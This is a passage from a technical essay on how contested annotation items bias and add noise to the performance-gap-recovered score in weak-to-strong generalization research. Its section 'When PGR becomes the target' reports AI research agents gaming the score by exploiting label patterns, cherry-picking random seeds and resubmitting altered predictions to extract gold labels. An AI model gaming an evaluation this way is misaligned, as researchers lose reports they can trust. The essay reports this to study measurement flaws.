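*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) shows that five votes can leave many items unsettled. Its dataset pairs 225 inference items, whose premises are photo captions, with the photographs. The same five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph. With captions, they were unanimous on 105 items, one person dissented on 68, and they were more divided on the other 52. With photographs, the counts were 92, 68 and 65.

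If every caption item were equally clear, however, with 85% of people choosing the same label, chance alone would make about 100 of the 225 items unanimous, give about 89 a single dissenter and give about 37 two or more dissenters. The real votes include too many divided items for chance alone to explain, but a single 4–1 vote is weak evidence about that item. The counts also can't be used to estimate how common contested items are elsewhere, because Riedler and colleagues chose only items whose original gold label was neutral.

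A sensible way to save money is to collect five labels for every item, then about 20 more for each item with any disagreement and for a random sample of the unanimous items. The final decision about whether an item is contested should use only the new labels, because most of these items were selected for disagreement in the first five.

In one of Nie and colleagues' items, someone sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. The original five annotators voted three to two for neutral over entailment, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment. If 94% of all annotators would choose entailment, five random annotators would produce a majority against it only about twice in 1,000 tries. But Nie and colleagues took their divided items from a development set of about 10,000, so chance alone would produce a few results like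 this. The first annotators may instead have followed a different convention, which the votes alone can't rule out.

Unanimous votes are more trustworthy than 3–2 votes. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 items on which the original five labels had agreed. The average label entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the 3–2 items from the same dataset.

With 100 labels per item, the label distribution is quite reproducible. A separate group of 100 people relabelled 200 items from each dataset, and their distributions were close to the first group's, with an average distance of 0.06 and 0.07 for the two inference datasets on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). But the two groups' majority labels matched on only 94% of the items from one dataset and 86% from the other. So even with 100 labels, the majority label isn't a dependable gold label when the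 vote is nearly tied.

This arithmetic assumes that a new random sample of people labels each item. If the same five people label the whole test set, their shared habits affect every item and don't average out. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, compared the four annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' dataset and found pairwise kappas of only 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator used the neutral label more often than the others did, and another used contradiction more often.

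These habits are hard to see on a single item. A classifier guessing which of the four had written a label and its explanation was right about 57% of the time from one example, against 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from groups of 50. It is therefore best to use a large pool, have each person label many items, and record who labelled what. A larger pool does not correct for drawing people from the wrong population.

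### Reasons and second judgments

In the second round of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). The rest were spread across enough items that 188 of the 500 had at least one label that counted as an error.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement interpreted like kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers counted only the labels that annotators still stood by. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels whose explanations most of the other annotators accepted. The increase to 0.69 is harder to interpret, because discarding readings that most annotators reject will raise agreement even if some are legitimate.

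Self-rejection, where annotators later reject their own explanations, is useful for removing bad labels but doesn't identify ambiguous items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* modelled these rejections and found a variance of 1.41 between annotators and close to zero between items. Even allowing for the small number of annotators, whether someone withdrew a label depended much more on the annotator than on the item.

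Asking annotators how sure they are doesn't help much to identify contested items. Riedler and colleagues' annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The average was about 5.4 on unanimous items and about 4.7 on items with a 3–2 split, so people on both sides of a contested item are usually fairly confident.

Their written reasons were more informative. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by the same person, for items where the pattern of disagreement changed between caption and photograph. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason. The same label can therefore reflect different readings of an item, and those readings may lead to different labels if the wording changes slightly.

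Having the same annotators label items again also shows how much they disagree with themselves. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that people who labelled techniques of social influence twice had an average alpha of 0.44 with their own earlier labels, compared with about 0.32 between different people. Experts agreed with themselves more than non-experts did, at 0.51 against 0.39. Low self-agreement doesn't have to mean carelessness, because people can also get better at a task with practice.

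*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two annotators who scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. The second time, their scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. Scores also changed most for the texts they had disagreed about most. Some of this is regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked some texts for the large gap between their first two scores, but some first-round disagreement clearly doesn't last.

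A label that stays the same after a second look is unlikely to be a momentary slip, though it can still be wrong, as in the vitamin D example.

### What experts can settle

Experts are most useful when the annotators may lack knowledge. At least two experts should judge each item independently, after reading the reasons but without seeing the vote counts, the gold label or any model's answer. If they know the subject, have read the reasons and still disagree, the item fits the definition of contested. If they agree, the item may have a right answer, or the experts may have learned the same convention. It isn't clear who would count as an expert on whether a remark is offensive.

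Some evidence suggests that a few trained people can find errors better than a large crowd. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors. The top 100 included 47 errors when they used the judgments of the three other trained annotators, and 35 when they used the votes of Nie and colleagues' 100 crowdworkers. A random ranking would give about 15. But the same four annotators also decided which labels counted as errors, by rejecting their own explanations, so the comparison favours people with the same training.

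The adjudicated sample needs some unanimous items because otherwise nobody will notice contested items that the votes missed. If experts check 100 random unanimous items and find none contested, as many as 3% of all unanimous items could still be contested.

### Why not use the model's own uncertainty?

A model's uncertainty does not reliably identify contested items, although marking the items on which it is unsure would take much less work. A model can be unsure about a long multiplication that has one correct answer, and sure about a contested item, such as the parachute item, because its training labels always settled such items the same way.

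Riedler and colleagues compared the uncertainty of 13 vision-language models with human disagreement and confidence. The median correlation was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs. Each item had only five labels, so the human measures are also noisy, which lowers the correlations.

Even with 100 labels per item, Kohli found a correlation of only 0.49 between human disagreement and the uncertainty of a model trained on majority labels. Label smoothing didn't improve this, because it makes every training label less certain by the same amount and so gives the model no information about which items are ambiguous. Training on the full label distributions raised the correlation to 0.64. That is high enough to help decide which items to send to more annotators, but this training required 100 labels for each of about 2,200 items.

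Using the student's own uncertainty has another problem. If evaluators drop the items on which the student is unsure, the student's accuracy on the rest will probably rise, even if the dropped items were difficult but not contested.

### Panels of language models

Another shortcut is to ask many language models for labels and treat their answers as a poll. Asking one model repeatedly won't work. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) distinguishes agreement between repeated runs of a model from agreement between different versions of the task, because a model can reproduce its labels perfectly across runs and still change them when the task is presented differently.

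A panel of different models seems more promising. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 1,000 items from each of Nie and colleagues' three datasets. They compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of the 100 human annotators who did, and measured error as the squared difference between the two shares, summed over labels and averaged over items.

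On this measure, the label of one randomly chosen person for an item with a 60/40 split has an expected error of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the combined labels of m randomly chosen people have an expected error of 0.48/m. Dividing one person's average error by the panel's error therefore gives the number of people who would do as well as the panel. On one of the inference datasets, this was 0.45 divided by 0.197, or about 2.3 people.

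The panel was worth about 3.8 people on the other inference dataset and 3.4 on the short stories. A different panel of 32 models, judging whether online comments were toxic, was worth only about 1.5 people.

The number is so low because the models tend to deviate from the human split in the same direction. If their deviations were independent, averaging 32 models would leave about 3% of the variance, but 34% to 44% remained on the three datasets. By Li and colleagues' estimate, an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about four people. Changing the order of the answer options changed some of the models' labels but didn't make the models independent. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the new labels were still more closely tied to the other models' labels than they would have been if the changes were independent.

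Li and colleagues asked each model for a single label, so models might do better if asked to estimate how people would split. But 32 models are a poor substitute for the 20 people needed to find even splits reliably. They would be more useful for choosing which items people should label first, as long as people also label a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

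## How contested items change performance gap recovered

Once someone has marked the contested items, it is possible to score the three models separately on the clear items and the contested ones. Each group then has its own PGR, and the overall PGR is a weighted average of the two:

PGR = w × PGR(clear) + (1 − w) × PGR(contested)

The weight w is the clear items' share of the total gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, and this share can be quite different from their share of the test set.

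### Where the formula comes from

The formula is easiest to derive by counting correct answers. Call the number of extra items that the student gets right, compared with the supervisor, its gain. Call the number of extra items that the ceiling gets right, again compared with the supervisor, the gap. Gains and gaps both add up across the two groups, so

PGR = (clear gain + contested gain) / (clear gap + contested gap)

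Each group's gain is its PGR multiplied by its gap. Substituting this into the numerator gives the weighted average.

A group of items counts towards performance gap recovered (PGR) in proportion to how much better the ceiling model does on it than the supervisor. A thousand easy items that every model gets right therefore have no effect, while fifty contested items can have a large effect if the ceiling model has learned how the annotators tended to label them.

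The weighted average is undefined when the supervisor and the ceiling do equally well on the contested items, because PGR(contested) then divides by zero. The version with gains and gaps still works. If the ceiling does worse than the supervisor on the contested items, w is greater than 1.

### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a test set has 800 clear items and 200 contested ones, all with yes-or-no labels. On the clear items, the supervisor is right 75% of the time (600 items), the student 87% (696) and the ceiling 95% (760). The student recovers 96 of the 160 items between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR on clear items is 0.60. These numbers stay fixed throughout the example.

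Now suppose that the gold label of each contested item is effectively a coin flip. This could happen if people split evenly on these items and a different random person labelled each one. No model can predict a coin flip, so the supervisor, student and ceiling can each expect to get 100 of the 200 right. Their overall accuracies are 70%, 79.6% and 86%, all lower than on the clear items alone. But the gain is still 96 items and the gap is still 160, so PGR stays at 0.60.

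The result is different if the gold labels follow a convention, for example, if the annotators nearly always chose entailment for items like the one about the parachute. The supervisor might learn part of this convention and match 60% of the contested gold labels, while the ceiling learns more of it and matches 70%. The gap then grows by 20 items to 180, and PGR depends on how closely the student follows the convention.

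| Contested gold labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain / gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 96 / 160 | 0.60 |
| Convention, which the student ignores | 60% | 50% | 70% | 76 / 180 | 0.42 |
| Convention, which the student copies from the supervisor | 60% | 60% | 70% | 96 / 180 | 0.53 |
| Convention, which the student learns as well as the ceiling | 60% | 70% | 70% | 116 / 180 | 0.64 |

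A student that ignores the convention gets 20 fewer contested items right than the supervisor, although its answers on those items are as defensible as the gold labels. Its PGR on the contested items is −1, with a weight of 20/180, which lowers its total PGR to 0.42. A student that copies the supervisor matches its score on these items, but the student's total PGR still falls to 0.53 because the ceiling's lead over the supervisor has grown by 20 items that have little to do with the task. PGR rises, to 0.64, only for a student that learns the convention better than its supervisor did.

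Under three training methods with PGRs of 0.42, 0.53 and 0.64, the student is equally skilled on the clear items and differs only in how well it guesses the annotators' habits. Someone comparing the PGRs would probably conclude, wrongly, that the method with 0.64 had drawn out the most knowledge.

The ranking can even reverse. Suppose a better student gets 89% of the clear items right, which gives it a PGR of 0.70 on those items. If it ignores the convention, its overall PGR is 92/180, or 0.51, and it ranks below the weaker student that copies the supervisor.

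A convention can also lower a student's PGR when it is so simple that the supervisor learns it as well as the ceiling does. If both match 70% of the contested labels, the contested gap is zero. But a student that ignores the convention matches 40 fewer of those labels than the supervisor does, and its PGR drops to 56/160, or 0.35.

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training. Researchers try to undo the effect and check whether the model's average score returns to that of a clean model. If scores are too high on half the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the averages match even though the score on every question still differs from the clean model's. The paper therefore takes the absolute difference on each question before averaging. PGR also offsets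 gains against losses, so a loss on one group of items can hide a gain on another.

### Why conventions bias the score

The supervisor and the ceiling model both train on gold labels, so both can learn the annotators' convention directly. The student can learn only as much of it as the supervisor's labels reflect, unless its pretraining data included the gold labels or the annotators' guidelines. PGR therefore compares the student with two models that were trained on information it lacked.

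That access is intentional for clear items, where researchers want to know whether the strong model can do the task without gold labels. It makes much less sense for contested items, because a strong model may have learned a great deal about parachutes and English but can't use that to predict which of two reasonable readings a particular group of annotators preferred.

A student model can learn the errors in its weak labels when those errors follow a regular pattern. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on a set of science questions, using weak labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. When the errors came from a classifier that the student could imitate exactly, the student did little better than its labels. When the researchers instead flipped gold labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the errors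 had no pattern to learn and largely averaged out.

They also combined the two by adding random flips to the labels that were easy to imitate. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that those labels had before the flips. This suggests how a student could match 70% of the contested labels when its supervisor matches only 60%. If the supervisor follows a convention but lapses at random, the student can average out the lapses and learn the convention.

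Students also inherited a labeller's bias in a medical imaging study, *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), which trained image classifiers of various sizes on labels from a vision-language model. The labeller scored about 0.84 on a measure of how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones. The students scored between 0.841 and 0.865, and a much larger student did little better. The paper argues that a single score under weak supervision mixes the student's ability with the labeller's bias, and that researchers should report the limit set by the labeller alongside that score.

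Contested items can bias PGR in either direction. A training method that makes the student more willing to contradict the supervisor might help on clear items but lose the convention on contested ones. A method that encourages close imitation could preserve the convention on contested items but hurt performance on clear ones.

### Why random errors cancel

Errors in the gold labels are much less of a problem if they are uniformly random. Suppose that each test label is wrong with probability e, whatever the item and whatever the models answer. A model with true accuracy A then has an expected measured accuracy of

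(1 − e)A + e(1 − A) = e + (1 − 2e)A

PGR = (1 − 2e)(student − weak) / [(1 − 2e)(ceiling − weak)] = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The e disappears when one accuracy is subtracted from another, and the factor (1 − 2e) cancels in the division, as long as e isn't one half. With 10% errors in the example, the expected gap shrinks from 16 points to 12.8, but the expected gain shrinks by the same proportion. This assumes the three models stay the same. Errors in the gold training labels could make the supervisor and the ceiling worse, which might well change PGR.

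*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper on weak-to-strong generalization, writes PGR in terms of excess risk, which is a model's error above the lowest error any model could achieve. This doesn't change the value of PGR, because the unavoidable error is the same for all three models and cancels when their errors are subtracted.

Random labels on contested items alone have a slightly different effect, because the errors aren't spread evenly over the test set. On an item with a 60/40 split, one random annotator's label matches the majority answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40%, so choosing the majority answer over the other raises expected accuracy on that item by only 0.2. On a clear item, where all annotators agree, choosing the right answer raises it by 1. In general, the gain is the difference between the two shares, so an evenly split item contributes nothing.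 Random labelling therefore gives contested items less weight, which moves PGR towards its value on the clear ones.

Whether labels on contested items are close to coin flips or follow a convention depends largely on who labelled them. Labels from a large, varied pool of people assigned items at random will be close to coin flips, while a small team, or a guideline that settles the hard cases, will produce a convention.

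Scores on the contested items can show whether a model has learned something about the original annotators. Suppose a large new sample of annotators splits almost evenly on each of the 200 contested items. A model that has learned nothing about the original annotators should match about half of their labels, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A ceiling that matches 70% has almost certainly learned something about them. The supervisor probably has too, since its 60% is nearly three standard errors above chance.

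### How large the noise is

Coin-flip items leave the expected PGR at 0.60, but they make any single measurement less reliable. Some of the noise is in the student's gain, and that part is the easiest to calculate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. For each item here, the difference is 1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the supervisor is right, and 0 otherwise. If the two models differ on a share d of the n items, and the student's accuracy is higher by g, the standard error of g is approximately

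√((d − g²) / n)

With coin-flip labels on the contested items, the gain g is 0.096 and the gap is 0.16. If the student and the supervisor differ on 10% of the 1,000 items, the standard error of the gain is 0.0095. Dividing this by the gap gives a standard error of PGR of about 0.06. If they differ on 20% of the items, the standard error of PGR is about 0.09.

The contested items could account for this whole increase. Suppose the two models disagree on 100 clear items and the student is right on 98 of them. The models then differ on 10% of the test set if they agree on all the contested items, and on 20% if they disagree on half of them. The extra 100 disagreements don't change the expected gain, because the gold label is equally likely to match either model, but they widen the 95% interval for PGR from roughly 0.48–0.72 to 0.43–0.77.

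Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets gives a standard error for PGR of about 0.12, which is too large. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the difference between two models on a single question is about A(1 − A), where A is the accuracy of one of them. Setting A to the student's accuracy gives a standard error for PGR of about 0.08. The true figure could be lower, because a student that has learned to imitate its supervisor may disagree with it less than two ordinary models disagree with each other.

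Collecting more items reduces this noise, though halving it takes four times as many. More items don't reduce the bias from a convention. With 100,000 items in the same proportions, the error bar would be narrow, but the student that ignores the convention would still get a biased score of about 0.42.

These calculations treat the gap as known exactly, but it is noisy too. If the ceiling and the supervisor differ on 20% of items, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points. With the gain fixed, moving the gap up or down by that amount would change PGR from 0.60 to about 0.55 or 0.65. The errors in the gain and the gap are correlated because both depend on the supervisor's score, so it is simpler to resample the test items with replacement many times and recalculate PGR each time. Miller considers this method, called bootstrapping, unnecessary for plain averages but makes an exception for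 complicated estimators, and PGR seems to qualify because it is a ratio of two differences.

The samples should keep related items together. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, and a model that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. Contested items can also be related if several depend on one ambiguous passage.

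Resampling items leaves out the variation between training runs. Repeating the training with different random seeds measures that variation, but Wang points out that testing every run on the same questions misses the noise from the choice of questions. A full error bar for PGR has to include both sources of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to PGR, a reported standard error of 0.06 should be between 0.10 and 0.15.

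### What happens when the gap is small

Dividing by the gap magnifies every error in the student's accuracy. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student has an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The PGR error is nearly five times larger because the gap is about 21 points. With a gap of 2 points, the same error in accuracy would become ± 0.45 in PGR.

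Contested items can produce such a small gap. If the example had 200 clear items and 800 coin-flip items, with the same accuracies as before, the expected PGR would still be 0.60, but the gap would be only 4 points. If the student and the supervisor disagreed on half of the contested items, the measured PGR would have a standard error of about 0.5 and would be of little use for judging the student.

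Real experiments have had far smaller gaps. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six sets of preference comparisons. On one set, about the safety of replies, the supervisor's accuracy was 87.97% and the ceiling's was 88.05%. The test set has 1,222 items, so the gap was about one item. A student with 89.20% accuracy therefore got a PGR of 1,537.5%, and another with 91.33% got about 4,200%.

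On a set about helpfulness, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was 0.26 points, or about 6 of 2,332 items, and a student that did 3.4 points worse than its supervisor had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of −1,315.4%. In both cases, the gap was smaller than the variation between training runs, so a different seed could have put the ceiling below the supervisor and reversed the sign of every PGR. Le and colleagues warn about such extreme values and report the plain gain in accuracy next to PGR.

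The ceiling can also fall below the supervisor when the test labels come from a different source than the training labels. In one experiment, Le and colleagues trained models on one helpfulness dataset and tested them on another. The supervisor scored 59.4% and the ceiling 58.4%. One student scored 67.6%, but dividing its 8-point gain by a gap of −1 would give a PGR of about −8, as if it had failed badly. A difference in labelling conventions could explain the ceiling's lower score, since the ceiling may have learned the first dataset's convention more thoroughly than the supervisor did. But the datasets also differ in prompts and reply style, so the result doesn't show that conventions were responsible.

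Averaging PGRs from several datasets is risky because one dataset with a tiny gap can dominate the result. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) calls the values of a similar ratio "noisy and heavy tailed", and averages the underlying scores before dividing. Burns and colleagues used medians across their language datasets, which also limits the influence of extreme values.

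### Scores above 1 and below 0

PGR usually lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range. When the gap is positive, a PGR above 1 means the student beat the ceiling, and a negative PGR means it did worse than the supervisor. Either can happen even when the gap is reasonably large.

On another of Le and colleagues' datasets, the supervisor scored 70.0%, the ceiling 72.5% and the student 73.1%, for a PGR of 123%. The student's lead over the ceiling was about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may have been chance. Another possible explanation is that the ceiling may have memorised a few arbitrary choices in the gold labels for contested items. A supervisor's labels can be smoother, so the student might learn less of that noise. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

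A negative PGR is worrying when the student does worse than its supervisor on clear items, but the convention for labeling contested items can also make PGR negative. Suppose the student in the example gets 77% of the clear items right, 16 more items than its supervisor. If it ignores the convention, it loses 20 contested items, and its PGR is −4/180, or about −0.02. A negative PGR is usually taken to mean that the student learned less than its supervisor, but this student is better on the only items that have a right answer.

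### When PGR becomes the target

The bias and the noise matter more when someone uses PGR to choose between many methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to raise PGR on a set of chat preferences. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 after a further five days.

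The agents also raised the score in ways unrelated to the intended skill. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On a coding task, an agent grouped solutions by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups had more correct solutions. These tasks have right answers, so the patterns aren't strictly labelling conventions. But they affect PGR in the same way, because a method can score well by learning regularities in the labels without understanding the items.

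In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Coin-flip items make it easier to get a high score by luck. Suppose that 20 training runs in the 1,000-item example do equally well on the clear items and answer the 200 contested items independently at random. The best run will match about 13 more contested labels than average, which raises its PGR from 0.60 to about 0.68. Real runs would agree on many of the items, so the increase would normally be smaller.

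The agents used PGR to extract gold labels. For each of the five test items they were least certain about, they changed the answer, resubmitted the predictions and checked whether the score went up. With a gap of 160 items, each additional correct answer raises PGR by 0.006, which is easy to detect if the score isn't rounded.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used shortcuts on the mathematics and coding tasks. The best method from the chat task also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, so it wasn't only exploiting patterns in the chat labels. But on a larger model with Anthropic's production training system, the team's best attempt improved accuracy by only half a point, within the noise.

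The PGR of 0.97 is harder to interpret because Wen and colleagues give a single figure for all the preference comparisons, many of which may be contested. A student could reach that score by judging the clear comparisons almost as well as the ceiling does, or by doing somewhat worse on those and making up the difference on contested ones.

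## How training choices make a student reproduce, sharpen or override

Two students can have the same PGR and treat contested items very differently, partly because of their training. No published weak-to-strong experiment seems to report results separately for items on which people disagree, so evidence about how a training method affects those items has to come from the method's formula and from experiments on related questions.

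### Plain training

Weak-to-strong training normally minimises cross-entropy, which extends log loss to soft labels. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of w and the student gives it f, the loss on that item is

−w ln f − (1 − w) ln(1 − f)

The loss is lowest when the student's probability f equals the weak label w, so plain training pulls the student towards reproducing the weak label, including its degree of confidence. The pull is proportional to the difference between f and w. When the weak label is 0.55 and the student gives 0.58, the difference is 0.03 and the item hardly affects training. If the weak label is first rounded to a hard "yes" (1), the difference is 0.42, so the item pulls 14 times as strongly, and towards certainty. Choosing to round the weak labels before training therefore means choosing to sharpen.

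In practice, students copy their supervisors imperfectly, partly because they start with leanings from pretraining. Burns and colleagues found that when a student is much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on gold labels often rises and then falls within a single pass through the training data, as it learns to predict the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised median PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. But finding the best moment takes gold labels, which a real application wouldn't have.

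Longer training probably also moves a student's answers on contested items away from its own leanings and towards the supervisor's. If researchers use gold labels to choose when to stop, they will also favour the point where the student best matches the gold labels' convention for those items.

### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss is the extra training term that Burns and colleagues used to reward students for confidence in their own answers. For each item, the method

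1. rounds the student's current probability to 1 or 0, depending on whether it is above a threshold,
2. mixes this hardened guess with the weak label, giving the guess a weight of α and the weak label a weight of 1 − α, and
3. trains the student towards the mixture.

The weight rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the weak label is 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5. The table shows the resulting target for two students whose predictions are both close to 0.5.

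| Weight α | Target for a student at 0.45 | Target for a student at 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

Plain training would bring both students to 0.55. A weight of 0.75 instead turns the small difference between their starting points into a confident disagreement. The student that starts at 0.45 overrides the weak label and becomes 86% confident in "no", while the student that starts at 0.58 sharpens the label to 89% "yes".

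If annotators really split 55 to 45 on the item, a student that reports 0.55 has an expected log loss of 0.69. Sharpening to 0.89 raises this to 1.05, and overriding to 1.16. Expected accuracy stays at 55% with sharpening and falls only to 45% with overriding.

Under this formula, with a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 or more, the target is always on the side the student already favours. With a weight of 0.75, for example, even a weak label of 0.99 gives the student at 0.45 a target of only 0.25. The weak label on an item therefore can't change the student's answer to that item by itself, though the answer may still change because of what the student learns from other items, or early in training while the weight is low. With a weight of 0.25, a weak label above two thirds or below one third determines which side the target is on.

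This is useful when the item is clear, the supervisor is unsure and the student leans toward the correct label. But a contested item can have the same numbers, 0.55 from the supervisor and 0.58 from the student, and the loss will treat both items the same way.

EleutherAI tried a different confidence term that uses the student's probability without rounding it, which makes the term a penalty on uncertainty. When the student's probability is 0.58, this term pushes it towards certainty about a fifth as hard as the rounded version with the same weight, and at exactly 0.5 it doesn't push at all. It therefore sharpens the student's predictions less on contested items, but it wasn't convincingly better than plain training.

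Burns and colleagues also tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. If the weak label is 0.55, a student that predicts 0.58 gets a target of 0.63, and one that predicts 0.45 gets 0.50. The target always moves the student toward the answer the weak label favors, even when the supervisor's preference is slight, so on a single item this version sharpens the weak label and never overrides it. It beat plain training on two language tasks in early experiments but did worse than the main confidence loss.

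### A threshold that depends on the batch

Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. They did this because each dataset had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. Batches on the language tasks had 32 items. EleutherAI processed items one at a time and used the median of the last 32 predictions as the threshold, which has much the same effect.

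As a result, a contested item's target depends on the other items in its batch. Suppose the student gives one contested item a 0.58 probability of "yes" and is very confident on the other 31. If at least 16 of those are "yes" items, the contested item falls in the lower half and its hardened guess is "no", which gives a target of 0.14. If 15 or fewer are, the guess is "yes" and the target is 0.89. When each of the other items is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the two targets are also equally likely, whichever answer the student and the supervisor favour.

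The average of the two targets is 0.51, which is close to the weak label. So if contested items are rare, the batch threshold gives them noisy targets but doesn't consistently sharpen them.

This changes when contested items are common. If eight of the 32 items are contested, the one with the highest student probability gets a hardened "yes" about 92% of the time, and the one with the lowest gets a "no" just as often. Tiny differences in the student's probabilities then determine whether a contested item becomes a confident "yes" or "no". Half the items in a batch must also become "yes", even if most annotators would label nearly all of the contested ones "no".

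Burns and colleagues report that setting the threshold this way made little difference for most models and datasets but helped considerably in a few cases.

### Does the confidence loss work?

In the 2023 experiments, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. This gain probably comes mostly from clear items that the supervisor got wrong. For smaller students, however, the loss did slightly worse than plain training, and it helped little or did harm on some datasets.

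In EleutherAI's replication, which used much smaller models, the confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a t-test and 0.079 on a rank-based test). If the method had no effect, it would win on 16 or more datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so the higher p-values on the other two tests suggest that its few losses were large compared with its wins. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at this model size.

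In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) report a case where the confidence loss made the student less accurate than its supervisor. They trained a 14-billion-parameter student on GPT-2's labels for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The supervisor was right 64.9% of the time. The student reached 65.9% with plain training but only 62.2% with the confidence loss, a PGR of about −11%. With a better supervisor, the student reached 82.5% with the confidence loss and 80.9% with plain training.

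A plausible explanation is that the student learned too little about the task from GPT-2's labels before the confidence term began reinforcing its guesses. On a contested item, the term could reinforce a guess even with a good supervisor, since there may be no right answer for the student to favour.

### Agreement between student and supervisor

Agreement is a useful measure of copying because a student that makes no mistakes agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. After plain training, Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some of the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which means the student matched the gold labels better than the labels it had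 trained on.

Contested items complicate this. In the test set of 800 clear items and 200 contested ones with coin-flip gold labels, the supervisor is right 70% of the time overall. Suppose three students answer every clear item correctly and differ only on the contested ones.

| On contested items, the student | Overall agreement | Agreement where the supervisor is "right" | Agreement where the supervisor is "wrong" |
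|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 80% | 100% | 33% |
| Answers independently | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| Always overrides | 60% | 86% | 0% |

The student that copies appears to have learned a third of the supervisor's errors, although it hasn't copied any real ones. Replacing copying with independent answers lowers agreement with the supervisor by 17 points where the supervisor is "wrong" and by only 7 where it is "right". The same number of answers change in both groups, but the "wrong" group is much smaller, so its percentage falls further. Contested items could therefore explain some of the selective drop in copying that Burns and colleagues found.

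The same caution applies to their finding that larger students copy errors less than smaller ones do. The result surprised them because larger models have more capacity to imitate. They suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models when data is limited, though people's errors may be easier to imitate.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students with the confidence loss on 15 of the same language tasks, using 12 pairs of open models. The student was right on 71.9% of the items where the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling was right, and on 42.2% of the items where the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong.

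These are yes-or-no tasks, so when the supervisor and the ceiling disagree, the student must agree with one of them. It agreed with the ceiling 71.9% of the time when the ceiling was right and 57.8% of the time when the ceiling was wrong. If the gold labels on all these items were coin flips, the two rates should be about equal. The 14-point difference suggests that the student could often tell what the gold label would be, either because the item had a right answer or because the student had learned the annotators' convention.

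Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's, as theoretical work on disagreement predicts. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. Students reverted to their initial leanings more often on new items than on training items. Training labels may therefore have less influence on a student's answers to new contested items than on its answers to those it trained on.

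### Which errors a student copies

Besides their test with simple classifiers, Burns and colleagues studied how the pattern of errors in the weak labels affects language models. They started with gold labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. In separate versions they flipped

- labels chosen at random,
- the labels of the longest prompts,
- the labels of the shortest prompts,
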